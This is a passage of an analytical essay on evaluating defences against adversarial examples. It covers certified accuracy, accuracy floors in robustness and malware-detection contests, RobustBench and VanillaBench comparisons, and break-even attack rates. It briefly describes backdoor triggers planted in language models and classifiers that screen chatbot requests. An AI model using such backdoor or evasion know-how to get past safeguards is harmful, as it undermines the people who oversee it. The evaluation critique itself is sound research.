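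Without noise in training, three of four combinations of model and dataset had certified accuracies of 14.4% to 33.3%, at or below the line. With noise, all four reached 68% to 100%. When Li tested a model trained on one dataset on the other, it scored exactly 33.3% on three classes, with all of its correct answers certified and no abstentions. Li describes this as near-chance accuracy, but a model that predicts the same class every time would produce exactly these figures. Random guessing would not, because no label would win a clear majority of the noisy copies and the method would abstain.

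Li also compared the certificates with an attack. He reported certified accuracy, which covers all samples, beside one minus the attack success rate, which covers only samples the smoothed model classifies correctly without an attack. Multiplying the second figure by the model's accuracy without an attack (79% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 88% on HIKARI-2021) converts it to a share of all samples. The result is approximate because the accuracies come from a separate run with a larger number of noisy copies.

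| Dataset and budget | One minus attack success rate | Estimated robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.05 | 91.4% | 72% | 67.5% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.15 | 91.4% | 72% | 59.4% |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.05 | 98.4% | 87% | 81.7% |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.15 | 100% | 88% | 70.0% |

The conversion removes between 40% and 80% of each gap. Li acknowledges that the denominators differ, but takes the large gap as a sign that 200 noisy copies per sample make the certificates too cautious. His own check gives little support for that explanation, since using 1,000 copies raised certified accuracy at 0.05 only from 67.5% to 68.1% on CIC-IDS-2018 and from 81.7% to 85.8% on HIKARI-2021.

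The distances don't match either, as Li notes. The attacker may change each feature by 0.05, while the certificate covers only changes whose overall length is at most 0.05. Changing all 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 by 0.05 gives a length of 0.05 × √14 = 0.187. For the 25 features in HIKARI-2021, it is 0.25. The certified accuracies in the table are therefore not lower bounds on accuracy under this attack. A stronger attack could push accuracy below them without contradicting any certificate.

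Li also reports certified accuracy of 55.0% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 65.0% on HIKARI-2021 at the matching lengths. At a budget of 0.05 per feature, true robust accuracy on these samples should therefore lie between 55% and about 72% on CIC-IDS-2018, and between 65% and about 87% on HIKARI-2021. Both ranges are well above the constant classifier's baseline.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.15 can make changes with L2 lengths of up to 0.56 and 0.75. With 200 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the largest possible certified radius is 0.456, so certified accuracy against this attacker is zero. A classifier that always names the same class would still be provably right on 25% and 33.3% of the samples.

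## Where to set the minimum accuracy of a usable classifier

A classifier can beat the constant classifier by a wide margin and still make too many mistakes to be worth using. No statistical test can determine the minimum accuracy a classifier needs to be usable. Contest organisers usually fix a minimum in advance. Other evaluators compare a defended model with an undefended one to see how much the defence reduces accuracy. A classifier's owner can also work out whether the defence prevents more harm than its extra mistakes cause.

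### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with a deliberately easy task, telling pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. Attackers may submit any picture, not just a slightly altered one, as long as all the human judges agree on what it shows. The classifier answers "bird" or "bicycle", or it abstains. A single wrong answer breaks the classifier, but an abstention doesn't. The first classifier to survive 90 days wins half the prize money.

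Under these rules, a model that abstains on every picture can't lose. It is a constant classifier whose one label is "abstain". Always answering "bird" would not work, because any ordinary photograph of a bicycle would break the model. Brown and colleagues therefore test each entry on a private set of clean pictures, the eligibility set. They word the requirement in three ways:

- The model must reach 80% accuracy on the eligibility set.
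- The model may abstain on at most 20% of the eligibility set.
- The model must have perfect accuracy on 80% of the eligibility set.

These are not equivalent. The table applies them to five imaginary models and an eligibility set of 500 birds and 500 bicycles. Abstentions count as mistakes in the accuracy column.

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | 80% accuracy | At most 20% abstention | Perfect on 80% |
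|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 200 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 850 | 150 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Depends on confidence |
| 700 | 100 | 200 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 500 (always "bird") | 500 | 0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 0 (always abstains) | 0 | 1,000 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The abstention limit rules out a model that always abstains, but it doesn't require accuracy, since a model that always answers "bird" meets it. That hardly matters in this contest, where attackers would break such a model at once, but it would matter in a test that scored only attack success rate or stability. The model with 700 right answers is correct on 70% of all pictures but 87.5% of those it answers, so whether it passes depends on how the organisers count abstentions.

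Requiring perfect accuracy on 80% of the pictures is the strictest demand if it refers to the pictures about which the model is most confident. A model with 150 mistakes would then pass only if all of them were among its 200 least confident answers. The organisers score the contest's warm-up round similarly. The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* code repository lists each model's accuracy at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of inputs that a model answers. A model can therefore score 100% under attack despite mistakes on up to a fifth of the attacked pictures.

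Two undefended networks in the warm-up score 98.8% and 100% on clean images at that coverage. Their scores fall to 2.5% and 1.6% under an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. A December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scores 100% on every test, clean or attacked. The minimum accuracy is therefore easy to reach with or without a defence.

It's less clear why the floor is 80%. Brown and colleagues say they set a floor to stop models from abstaining on everything, but 10% would do that just as well. As a standard of usefulness, 80% is very lenient, because the eligibility set contains only pictures that every judge found obvious, and few people would want a product that refused a fifth of those. But Brown and colleagues are asking whether anyone can build a classifier that makes no confident mistakes at all, and a lenient floor seems right for that purpose.

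Entrants could also try to get around the minimum accuracy with a model that recognises the eligibility pictures, answers those and abstains on everything else. Keeping the set private makes this difficult, though someone who submitted many entries might gradually learn its contents. Brown and colleagues reserve the right to run further tests, and cite a 2015 case in which the organisers of another AI competition barred a team from Baidu.

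A more ordinary way to exploit the contest's rules is to abstain on anything that looks unusual, since a model may abstain on any number of adversarial pictures. In practice, some unusual pictures are harmless. Carlini and colleagues point out that it may be acceptable to refuse adversarial inputs but not inputs that are merely noisy. For defences that abstain, they suggest plotting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how clean accuracy falls as the model abstains more readily.

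A contest can also penalize every abstention. Under the rules on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* page, any legitimate input that a model does not classify counts as a successful attack. The contest then needs no minimum accuracy to deter abstention, because always abstaining gives the worst possible result. However, this rule penalizes abstaining on a strange picture as much as mislabelling it, while the bird-or-bicycle contest does not penalize abstaining outside the clean test.

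An abstention can be penalized, but less than a mistake. If the penalty is a tenth as large, the model should answer whenever its probability of being wrong is below 10%. The right penalty is hard to set because it depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday photographs can check the ones the model declines to classify, whereas a car can't wait for a person to decide what is on the road.

### Limits for malware detectors

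A minimum accuracy doesn't work when one class is rare. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a detector that calls every file harmless is 99.9% accurate but catches nothing. Contests for malware detectors instead set separate limits on the true positive rate, which is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless files that it flags.

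Microsoft's 2020 contest had one track for people who built detectors and another for people who tried to evade them. In its announcement, *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020), Microsoft required detectors to find real malware at "moderate false-positive rates". Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, who won the defenders' track, give the actual limits:

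- a false positive rate of at most 1%;
- a true positive rate of at least 90%;
- an answer within five seconds.

The organisers checked entries on files that the entrants had not seen.

A detector that ignores its input can't meet both error limits, because it flags harmless and malicious files equally often. If it flags 1% of harmless files, it also catches only 1% of malware. This holds however rare malware is, because neither rate depends on the mix of files. The limits therefore exclude a detector that flags everything, which would otherwise win because it can't be evaded.

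They don't guarantee that an alarm is likely to be correct. The next table shows how four detectors would classify 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious.

| Detector | Malware caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "harmless" | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | – |
| Exactly at the 2020 limits | 90 | 999 | 98.99% | 8.3% |
| Flags all malware and half of harmless files | 100 | 49,950 | 50.05% | 0.2% |
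| Always "malicious" | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a detector exactly at the contest's limits is right in only about one alarm in twelve, and it is less accurate than a detector that never raises an alarm. On a test set that is half malicious, 98.9% of its alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right at one malicious file in 1,000, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, eleven times stricter than the contest's limit. A 1% limit on false positives is a reasonable entry test, but it may be far too loose for a detector that scans every file on a computer.

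The third row of the table is close to a real case. In the previous year's contest, the organisers supplied three detectors and set their thresholds so that each would catch every malware sample in the contest. The *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* page from Elastic, a software company, reports that one model had a false positive rate below 0.5%, but the two deep learning models flagged more than half of all harmless files. Elastic describes none of the three as ready for real use. A low evasion rate against the deep learning models would have been hard to interpret, since they might flag a file that had nothing unusual about it.

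The minimum true positive rate matters because of how the 2020 contest chose its attack samples. *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), by a co-organiser at the security company CUJO AI, reports that the samples were malware that all three detectors in the contest caught before it was altered. The evasion rate was therefore an attack success rate, which excludes malware that a detector misses from the start. A detector that caught only the most blatant malware could have scored well. A minimum true positive rate of 90% limits the excluded share to at most a tenth of malware.

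Passing the entry test is weak evidence of robustness. Quiring and colleagues report evasion rates from 23% to 94% for detectors in the contest. Their own system combined several classification models with a defence that tracks earlier queries. A cap on false alarms makes such combinations harder to build. If a system flags a file whenever any of three models does, and each model independently flags 1% of harmless files, the system flags 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, of harmless files. Each model would need a false positive rate of about 0.33% or lower for the system to pass.

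The limit of five seconds per file also rules out some defences. Randomised smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies per input, for example, would have to process 20,000 copies a second to meet it. Whether it is fair to reject a defence for being too slow depends on the use, and for some uses even five seconds would be too long.

Strict entry requirements may also discourage entrants. About 60 people registered for the 2020 contest, but only two submitted a valid detector. The co-organiser from CUJO AI blames the work needed to supply a complete, working detector of the kind that companies sell. He doesn't mention the error limits.

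### Newer contests and classifiers that guard chatbots

The 1% limit was still in use in 2025, in a contest for detecting malicious Android apps. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* (Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues) presents the contest as a test of machine learning as a first line of defence. Two of its three tracks used altered malware, and the third tested how detectors cope as apps change over time. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning system and reports that entrants needed a false positive rate below 1% on harmless apps. It justifies this limit on the grounds that false alarms annoy users, slow devices and block harmless apps.

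A limit on false positives fixes the detector's threshold. DeepTrust passes an app through a fixed sequence of neural networks, and the first network whose condition is met gives the final score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the threshold, DeepTrust flags the app as malicious. A lower threshold catches more malware, including altered malware, but it also flags more harmless apps. Without a common limit, an entrant could improve a detector's robustness just by lowering its threshold.

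A 1% limit on false positives is enough for this contest if it scores detectors on all malware under attack, not only on the malware they caught before the attack. A detector that calls every app harmless meets the limit but catches no malware. One that flags apps at random can catch at most 1% of malware within the limit, so 1% is the chance baseline for detection.

The baseline also helps readers interpret the results. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that DeepTrust beat the next-best entry by up to 266% when attackers altered the features directly. This margin is relative, so at its largest, DeepTrust's score was 3.66 times the runner-up's. If scores can't exceed 100%, the runner-up scored at most 27.3% in that test. A rise from 2% to 7.3% and one from 27% to 99% would both give this margin but would mean very different things to a user.

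Organisers of contests on other kinds of attack also ask for useful models. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden trigger in a model during training. ACL's *Call for Participation* (2025) describes a 2026 contest on removing backdoors from language models, where the goal is to restore a model's integrity while preserving its usefulness on clean tasks. Without the usefulness condition, a defence could remove the trigger's effect by making the model give the same answer to every input.

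The same reasoning applies to a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot and blocks harmful ones. If it blocks every request, no attacker can get past it. With a million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 wrongful refusals, and a rate of 0.1% still means 1,000. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that just met the 2020 contest's limits would be wrong in about 92% of its refusals, as with rare malware. Testers also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A classifier that blocks requests containing suspicious words could have a low false positive rate on ordinary conversation but do no better than guessing at telling these requests from harmful ones.

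Checking a low limit on the false positive rate takes a large test set. If a detector's actual rate is 3%, three times the limit, it still has a 19% chance of passing a test on 100 harmless files by flagging at most one. With 1,000 harmless files, the measured rate of a detector whose actual rate is 1% will usually fall between about 0.4% and 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. An accuracy floor of 80% is easier to check relative to its size, since the margin of error on 1,000 inputs is about 2.5 percentage points.

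### Distance from an undefended model

A fixed accuracy floor does not account for how hard the task is. 80% accuracy is mediocre on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, an undefended WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75%. The most robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models in Bunzel's study VanillaBench have clean accuracies of 75.13% and 78.80%, so both would fail an 80% floor. Correcting accuracy for chance adjusts for the number of classes, but not for similar-looking classes or poor image quality.

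Comparing each defended model with an undefended one avoids this problem, because both face the same difficulty. Bunzel does this for all 186 defended models that RobustBench listed in four categories. He subtracts a reference accuracy from each model's clean accuracy, and the result depends heavily on the reference. His main source is Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. He takes the best accuracy, the median and the median of the top ten from it, each calculated with and without models that used extra training data. He also uses the best result available by the year the defended model appeared, and the accuracy of an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture.

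The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found an undefended result for exactly the same architecture.

| Test and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best | Loss against median | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
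| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

A rule that a defence may lower accuracy by at most ten points would reject the average defended ImageNet model if the reference were the best undefended model, but accept it if the reference were the median undefended model or an undefended model with the same architecture. Comparing with the best model combines the accuracy lost to the defence with the accuracy gained from a larger network and more data. Owners want to know how much accuracy they would gain by training the same network without the defence, and comparing models with the same architecture comes closer to showing this. That comparison is still imperfect, because about a quarter of the defended CIFAR models used extra training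 data, which can hide part of the loss.

Using the best result of the same year hardly changes the figures, since undefended models reached 99.50% on CIFAR-10 by 2020 and 91.00% on ImageNet by 2022. Defended models have improved more recently, with their mean clean accuracy on ImageNet rising from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. A fixed minimum accuracy that only the best defended models reached in 2019 would exclude few of the newer ones.

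Bunzel argues that buyers need to know these gaps to make decisions. A clean accuracy of 84% could mean a loss of two points, which he thinks may be acceptable in exchange for protection, or ten, which may make the model unusable. He offers these as illustrations and does not propose a cutoff. Equal gaps in points can also represent different relative increases in errors. The average defended CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ2 category misclassifies 8.2% of images, compared with 4.7% for matched architectures, an increase of 74%. On ImageNet the loss is more than twice as large in points, but the error rate rises from 18.4% to 26.9%, an increase of only 46%.

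### How far to trust the VanillaBench figures

For 94 of the 184 defended models with a matched architecture, Bunzel found no published result for the exact network, so he used a related one as a proxy. For example, he compares WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Judging by the exact matches, this seems to matter little on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the average loss is 3.5 points smaller with exact matches, though there are only ten of those.

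At least one proxy on CIFAR-100 looks wrong. Bunzel lists the top model's accuracy as 75.13%, 20.21 points below its undefended counterpart's. That would put the counterpart at 95.34%, the same figure he uses for this proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A larger network of the same family reaches only about 81% on CIFAR-100, so he probably used the CIFAR-10 value by mistake. If he did the same for other models of this type, the loss of 17.47 points is too high, and the 13.96 points from exact matches is a better estimate.

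Leaving out the two models that have no match also affects the average. The least accurate defended CIFAR-10 model in the study has a clean accuracy of 44.73%, which is 54.77 points below the best undefended model. No model in the matched comparison loses more than 15.76 points. Unless this model was compared with a network whose accuracy was about 60% or less, it must be one of the two left out, and its loss would have been the largest of all.

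Some figure captions disagree with the tables. One says that no defended CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the table is 87.49%. Another says that the defended CIFAR-100 models have clean accuracies of 79% to 95%, but the average in the table is 66.61%. The captions list a median of 93.58% for the ten best undefended ImageNet models, higher than the 91.00% that the tables list for the single best. The text says that only two defended models beat their matched reference, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, but elsewhere describes a third that beats its reference by 0.17. The tables are more consistent with each other and with RobustBench, so they are the safer source.

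A relative bar can be met by choosing a poor reference, a weakness that better data would not remove. If the undefended network outputs "cat" for every input, a defended version that does the same loses no accuracy. A small network with low accuracy may also have little accuracy to lose. An entrant who can choose the architecture can therefore reduce the gap in accuracy without making a better classifier, so a relative bar needs an absolute one beside it.

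### Weighing the loss against the gain

Neither a floor nor a gap reflects how often attacks happen, which is central to Carlini and colleagues' case for reporting clean accuracy. They argue that even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and mistakes on attacked inputs do little harm. They add that a mistake an attacker has chosen can do more harm than a random one, though how much more depends on the application.

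A short calculation makes the argument precise. Let p be the share of inputs that someone attacks. The accuracy an owner can expect from a model is

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

Call the clean accuracy that the defence costs the loss, and the robust accuracy that it adds the gain. The defended model is better when p × gain exceeds (1 − p) × loss. The two are equal at

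p = loss / (loss + gain).

The break-even attack share is the fraction of inputs attackers must alter for a defence's gain in robust accuracy to offset its loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the average defended model loses 7.59 points of clean accuracy relative to an undefended model of matched architecture. Its robust accuracy is 53.44%, compared with about 0% for an undefended model, so it gains about 53.44 points. The break-even share is therefore 7.59/(7.59 + 53.44), or about 12%, which means the average defence raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter at least about one input in eight.

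The next table repeats the calculation for all four categories, again assuming that undefended models score 0% under attack.

| Test and budget | Gain | Break-even share, matched architecture | Break-even share, best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.44 | 12.4% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 76.36 | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32.12 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 46.69 | 15.4% | 27.7% |

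With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 gives a share of about 30% instead of 35%.

Averages across models make defences look worse than they need to, because users can choose the best model. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entry (93.68% clean, 73.71% robust) loses only 1.10 points of clean accuracy compared with the undefended network on the same table and gains 73.71 points under attack, so the two have equal overall accuracy when 1.5% of inputs are attacked. Compared with the best undefended model, which has 99.50% clean accuracy, the top entry breaks even when 7.3% of inputs are attacked. The model with 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy would beat the undefended network on the table only if more than about 60% of inputs were attacked. The top entry would still be a better choice, since it is more accurate both with and without an attack.

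The same test applies to a classifier that always answers "cat". Compared with the undefended network, it loses 84.78 points of clean accuracy and gains 10 points under attack, so it outperforms that network only when attackers alter more than 89% of the inputs. Every defended model whose clean and robust accuracy both exceed 10% beats it, whatever share of the inputs is attacked.

So far, all mistakes cost the same. If a mistake on an attacked input costs k times as much as one on an ordinary input, the gain counts k times as much:

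p = loss / (loss + k × gain).

For the average CIFAR-10 defence, the break-even share falls from 12.4% to 1.4% when a mistake under attack costs 10 times as much as an ordinary one (k = 10), and to 0.14% when it costs 100 times as much. The share rises to 59% when a mistake under attack costs a tenth as much. The cost ratio therefore matters as much as the frequency of attacks.

Turned round, the formula gives the largest loss of clean accuracy that a defence can justify:

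largest loss = k × gain × p / (1 − p).

If a defense raises accuracy under attack by 53.44 points and all mistakes are equally harmful, the acceptable loss of clean accuracy is about half a point when 1% of inputs are attacked and 5.9 points when 10% are. If mistakes on attacked inputs are ten times as harmful as others, the acceptable loss at 1% is 5.4 points. The minimum clean accuracy is the undefended model's accuracy minus this loss, so it depends on the owner's estimate of the threat.

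Whether a malware detector is worth using depends on how much more harm a missed malicious file does than a false alarm. In every 100,000 files, a detector exactly at the 2020 contest's limits catches 90 malicious ones and raises 999 false alarms. If nobody alters the malware, the detector is better than none when a missed malicious file does at least 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. If attackers evade it on half of the files it would have caught, the ratio doubles to 22. Many owners would put the ratio even higher, since a false alarm may take a few minutes to deal with and an infection may do far more harm. A detector can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than labeling every file harmless.

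### Weak points of the cost calculation

The attack share p is usually unknown, and it can change once a defence is in place. It may fall below the share measured on the undefended system, because attackers move to systems where attacks work. It may also rise, if a few determined attackers respond to failure by submitting more inputs. An owner who has never noticed an attack can't conclude that p is zero, because successful attacks on images are designed to be hard to see.

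The gain is uncertain too. If half of the real attackers ignore the budget and always succeed, the average CIFAR-10 defence gains 26.7 points instead of 53.4, and the break-even share rises from 12% to 22%. The gain also shrinks if attackers are weak, because the undefended model would withstand some of their attacks. If it kept 20% accuracy under attack and the defended model still scored 53.44%, the break-even share would be 18.5%.

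Bunzel objects to combining clean and robust accuracy into a single number, since any weighted average hides part of the trade-off. This is a sound rule for publishing results, and readers who have both numbers can apply their own weights. But someone who has to choose one model must weigh the two, and it's better to do so with a stated attack share than by intuition.

Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to study adversarial examples: to stop actual attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human abilities, since people are far less easily fooled by small changes. Research done for the last two reasons has no attack share to estimate. A defence that lowers clean accuracy by 20 points may be useless in a product and still teach researchers something. Carlini and colleagues accordingly say only that a large loss of accuracy makes a defence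 useless in many situations.

### When a floor is good enough

Setting a fixed floor on clean accuracy implies an assumption about the share of inputs that will be attacked, even if nobody intended one. Suppose an undefended model has 95% clean accuracy and defended models reach 53.44% robust accuracy. A floor of 80% allows a defended model to lose 15 points of clean accuracy, and its robustness makes up for that loss only if at least 22% of inputs are attacked. If the true share is 1%, a defended model that just meets the floor has an expected accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 94% for the undefended model.

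A floor on clean accuracy can also be too strict. Suppose half of all inputs are attacked. A model with 75% clean and 60% robust accuracy has an expected accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 65% for a model with 85% clean and 45% robust accuracy. An 80% floor would exclude the first model, even though its expected accuracy is higher. Both models beat the undefended model, which would be right 47.5% of the time.

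Contest organisers still have good reasons to use a floor. They don't know where entrants will use their models, so they have no single attack share to put into the formula. A floor is also simple, and organisers can announce it before anyone has seen results, so entrants can't argue for whichever attack share favours their model. Checking clean accuracy takes one pass through the test set and no attacks, so organisers can reject trivial entries before spending time on them.

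A low accuracy floor is enough to block trivial entries. On ten balanced classes with 10,000 test inputs, guessing almost never gets above 11%, so a floor of 20% would exclude both guessers and constant classifiers. Raising the floor from 20% to 80% is a judgement about usefulness, which needs to be justified by the consequences of errors or by what undefended models achieve on the same task.

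## How the cutoff decides which models are compared

A minimum clean accuracy excludes models below it from the ranking, the averages and any chart of accuracy against robustness. The remaining models can support a different conclusion from the full set.

### Five models and four cutoffs

Take five invented CIFAR-10 models that face the same attack at the same budget.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional robustness |
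|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 42.1% |
| B | 88% | 56% | 63.6% |
| C | 84% | 58% | 69.0% |
| D | 62% | 44% | 71.0% |
| E | 45% | 33% | 73.3% |

The next table shows what a reader would conclude at each cutoff. The last column gives the correlation between clean and robust accuracy, which runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if more accurate models tend to be more robust.

| Cutoff | Models left | Best robust accuracy | Best conditional robustness | Mean robust accuracy | Correlation |
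|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A to E | C | E | 46.2% | +0.61 |
| 50% | A to D | C | D | 49.5% | +0.11 |
| 80% | A, B, C | C | C | 51.3% | −0.96 |
| 85% | A, B | B | B | 48.0% | – |

With two models left, the correlation is always exactly +1 or −1 unless they tie, so the last cell is empty.

The model with the highest robust accuracy stays the same until the cutoff passes 84%, but the one with the highest conditional robustness changes at every step. In this example, conditional robustness rises as clean accuracy falls, so the least accurate model left always ranks first. Applying an 80% cutoff raises mean robust accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and lowers mean conditional robustness by 5.5 points, from 63.8% to 58.3%.

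Model C misses the 85% cutoff by one point. If its true accuracy is 84% and the tester measures it on 1,000 pictures, it has about a one-in-five chance of scoring 85% or more. Whether B or C comes first would then depend on luck. With 10,000 pictures, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

A low cutoff is still useful. If we add a classifier that always answers "cat", with 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy, it has the highest conditional robustness, at 100%, and the correlation rises from +0.61 to +0.88. A cutoff of 20% removes this classifier and keeps the other five.

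### Why the correlation changes sign

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a model with 45% clean accuracy can't reach 50% under attack, while one with 95% can score anywhere from 0% to 95%. This limit alone produces a positive correlation between clean and robust accuracy. If clean accuracy had no other bearing on robustness, and models were spread evenly over all the pairs of values that the limit allows, the correlation would be +0.50. With an 80% cutoff it would be +0.11, because the limit differs little between models with 80% and 100% clean accuracy.

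The correlation of +0.61 for all five models is therefore close to what the limit alone produces, and it mostly reflects that D and E are poor classifiers. The correlation of −0.96 for A, B and C reflects a trade-off, since the more robust models among these three have lower clean accuracy. But with only three models, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

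Selecting the three models with the highest robust accuracy reverses the steep trade-off found among the three most accurate models. The three most robust are C, B and D, and the correlation between their accuracy and robust accuracy is +0.96. This filter removes A, which is accurate but fragile, and keeps D, which is mediocre on both measures.

### What RobustBench lets in

Many comparisons take their models from RobustBench, so its entry rules are the first filter. Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it meets three technical conditions:

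- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same answer each time it sees the same input.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying.

Defences that break these conditions often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained weights, though not necessarily with the public. The leaderboard can temporarily list a model without its weights, marked as unverified. None of these rules concerns clean accuracy.

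The gradient condition excludes the simplest constant classifier, whose scores don't depend on the input, but this is a side effect and easy to get around. Adding a very large number to an ordinary network's score for "cat" makes it always predict "cat", but its scores still vary with the picture, so its gradients aren't zero. With 10% robust accuracy, this network would rank above the undefended network at 0.0% and the entry that fell to 7.40% after extra restarts.

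Ranking by robust accuracy keeps poor classifiers out of the top of the table, as a cutoff would, because a model with 60% robust accuracy must have at least 60% clean accuracy. Poor classifiers can still appear at the bottom. The least accurate defended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's VanillaBench study has 44.73% clean accuracy, the same as the certified model in 92nd place.

Removing this one model would raise the mean clean accuracy of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from 87.49% to 87.93%, and their mean robust accuracy from 53.44% to about 53.65%. These changes are small because the averages cover so many models. The model would have a more visible effect on a ranking by conditional robustness, since its 73% is well above the 61% that a model with average clean and robust accuracy would have.

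Bunzel takes this model's loss of 54.77 points relative to the best undefended model as a sign that some defended models lose more clean accuracy than they retain under attack. That is true of this model, which has 32.64% accuracy under attack. A reader who thinks nobody would use such a model could fairly object to the example, and a 50% cutoff would exclude it.

The same cutoff affects different tests very differently. The next table gives the range of clean accuracy among the defended models in each category, calculated from the smallest, median and largest losses in VanillaBench.

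| Test and budget | Models | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 44.7% | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 88.0% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 53.8% | 65.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 52.9% | 75.3% | 81.5% |

An 80% cutoff keeps every model in the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 category and most in the other CIFAR-10 category, but it removes more than half of the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. An 85% cutoff removes every ImageNet model. A 50% cutoff removes no models from three of the categories and at most two from the remaining one, both of which Bunzel did not match to an undefended architecture.

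RobustBench's technical conditions also limit which models are compared. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions could bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them when reliable tests exist for the excluded kinds of defence. Until then, a trend among RobustBench models is weak evidence about excluded defences, such as randomised ones.

### Seventeen robust ImageNet models

Reznik and colleagues chose models by robust accuracy to study whether robust classifiers categorise pictures as people do. They started with the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025 and removed seven that were not independent of the networks used to make the test pictures, which left 17. The seven were two of those networks, a smaller version of each, and three models built on them.

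These models show in real data what the five invented ones show. Reznik and colleagues list clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack for each, measured on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Applying cutoffs to their list gives these results:

| Cutoff | Models left | Mean robust accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 51.0% | +0.76 |
| 75% | 11 | 53.8% | +0.64 |
| 77% | 6 | 57.8% | −0.37 |

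Without a cutoff, more accurate models are clearly more robust. Among the six most accurate models, the correlation is negative, but with so few models it is indistinguishable from zero. The two most accurate, with 79.6% and 79.1% clean accuracy, have the lowest robust accuracy of the six. MIMIR Swin-L, with 79.0% clean and 61.4% robust accuracy, leads on both robust accuracy and conditional robustness at all three settings.

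The range matters more for the question Reznik and colleagues asked. They correlated two measures of agreement with people against three properties of the models: size, clean accuracy and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The six correlations ran from −0.312 to +0.147, and none was significant.

With 17 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.48 to be significant, even before correcting for running six tests. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about two times in three.

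A narrow range of accuracy makes a real correlation harder to see. If r is the correlation in a broad group of models, and filtering on one of the two quantities shrinks the spread of that quantity to a fraction u of its former size, the correlation among the remaining models is about

r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

The 17 models have clean accuracies from 69.6% to 79.6%, a range of 10 points, compared with 28.6 points for the 30 defended ImageNet models in VanillaBench. The ratio of these ranges gives a u of roughly 0.35, which would shrink a correlation of 0.6 in the broader group to about 0.25 among the 17. The formula assumes a linear relation and a filter on clean accuracy. Reznik and colleagues filtered on robust accuracy, so this calculation illustrates the effect but does not correct their result.

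Random error makes the problem worse. An accuracy of 75% measured on 1,000 pictures has a margin of error of 2.7 points, which is large compared with a range of 10 points. The models share some of this error because they were tested on the same pictures, and the shared part doesn't affect comparisons between them.

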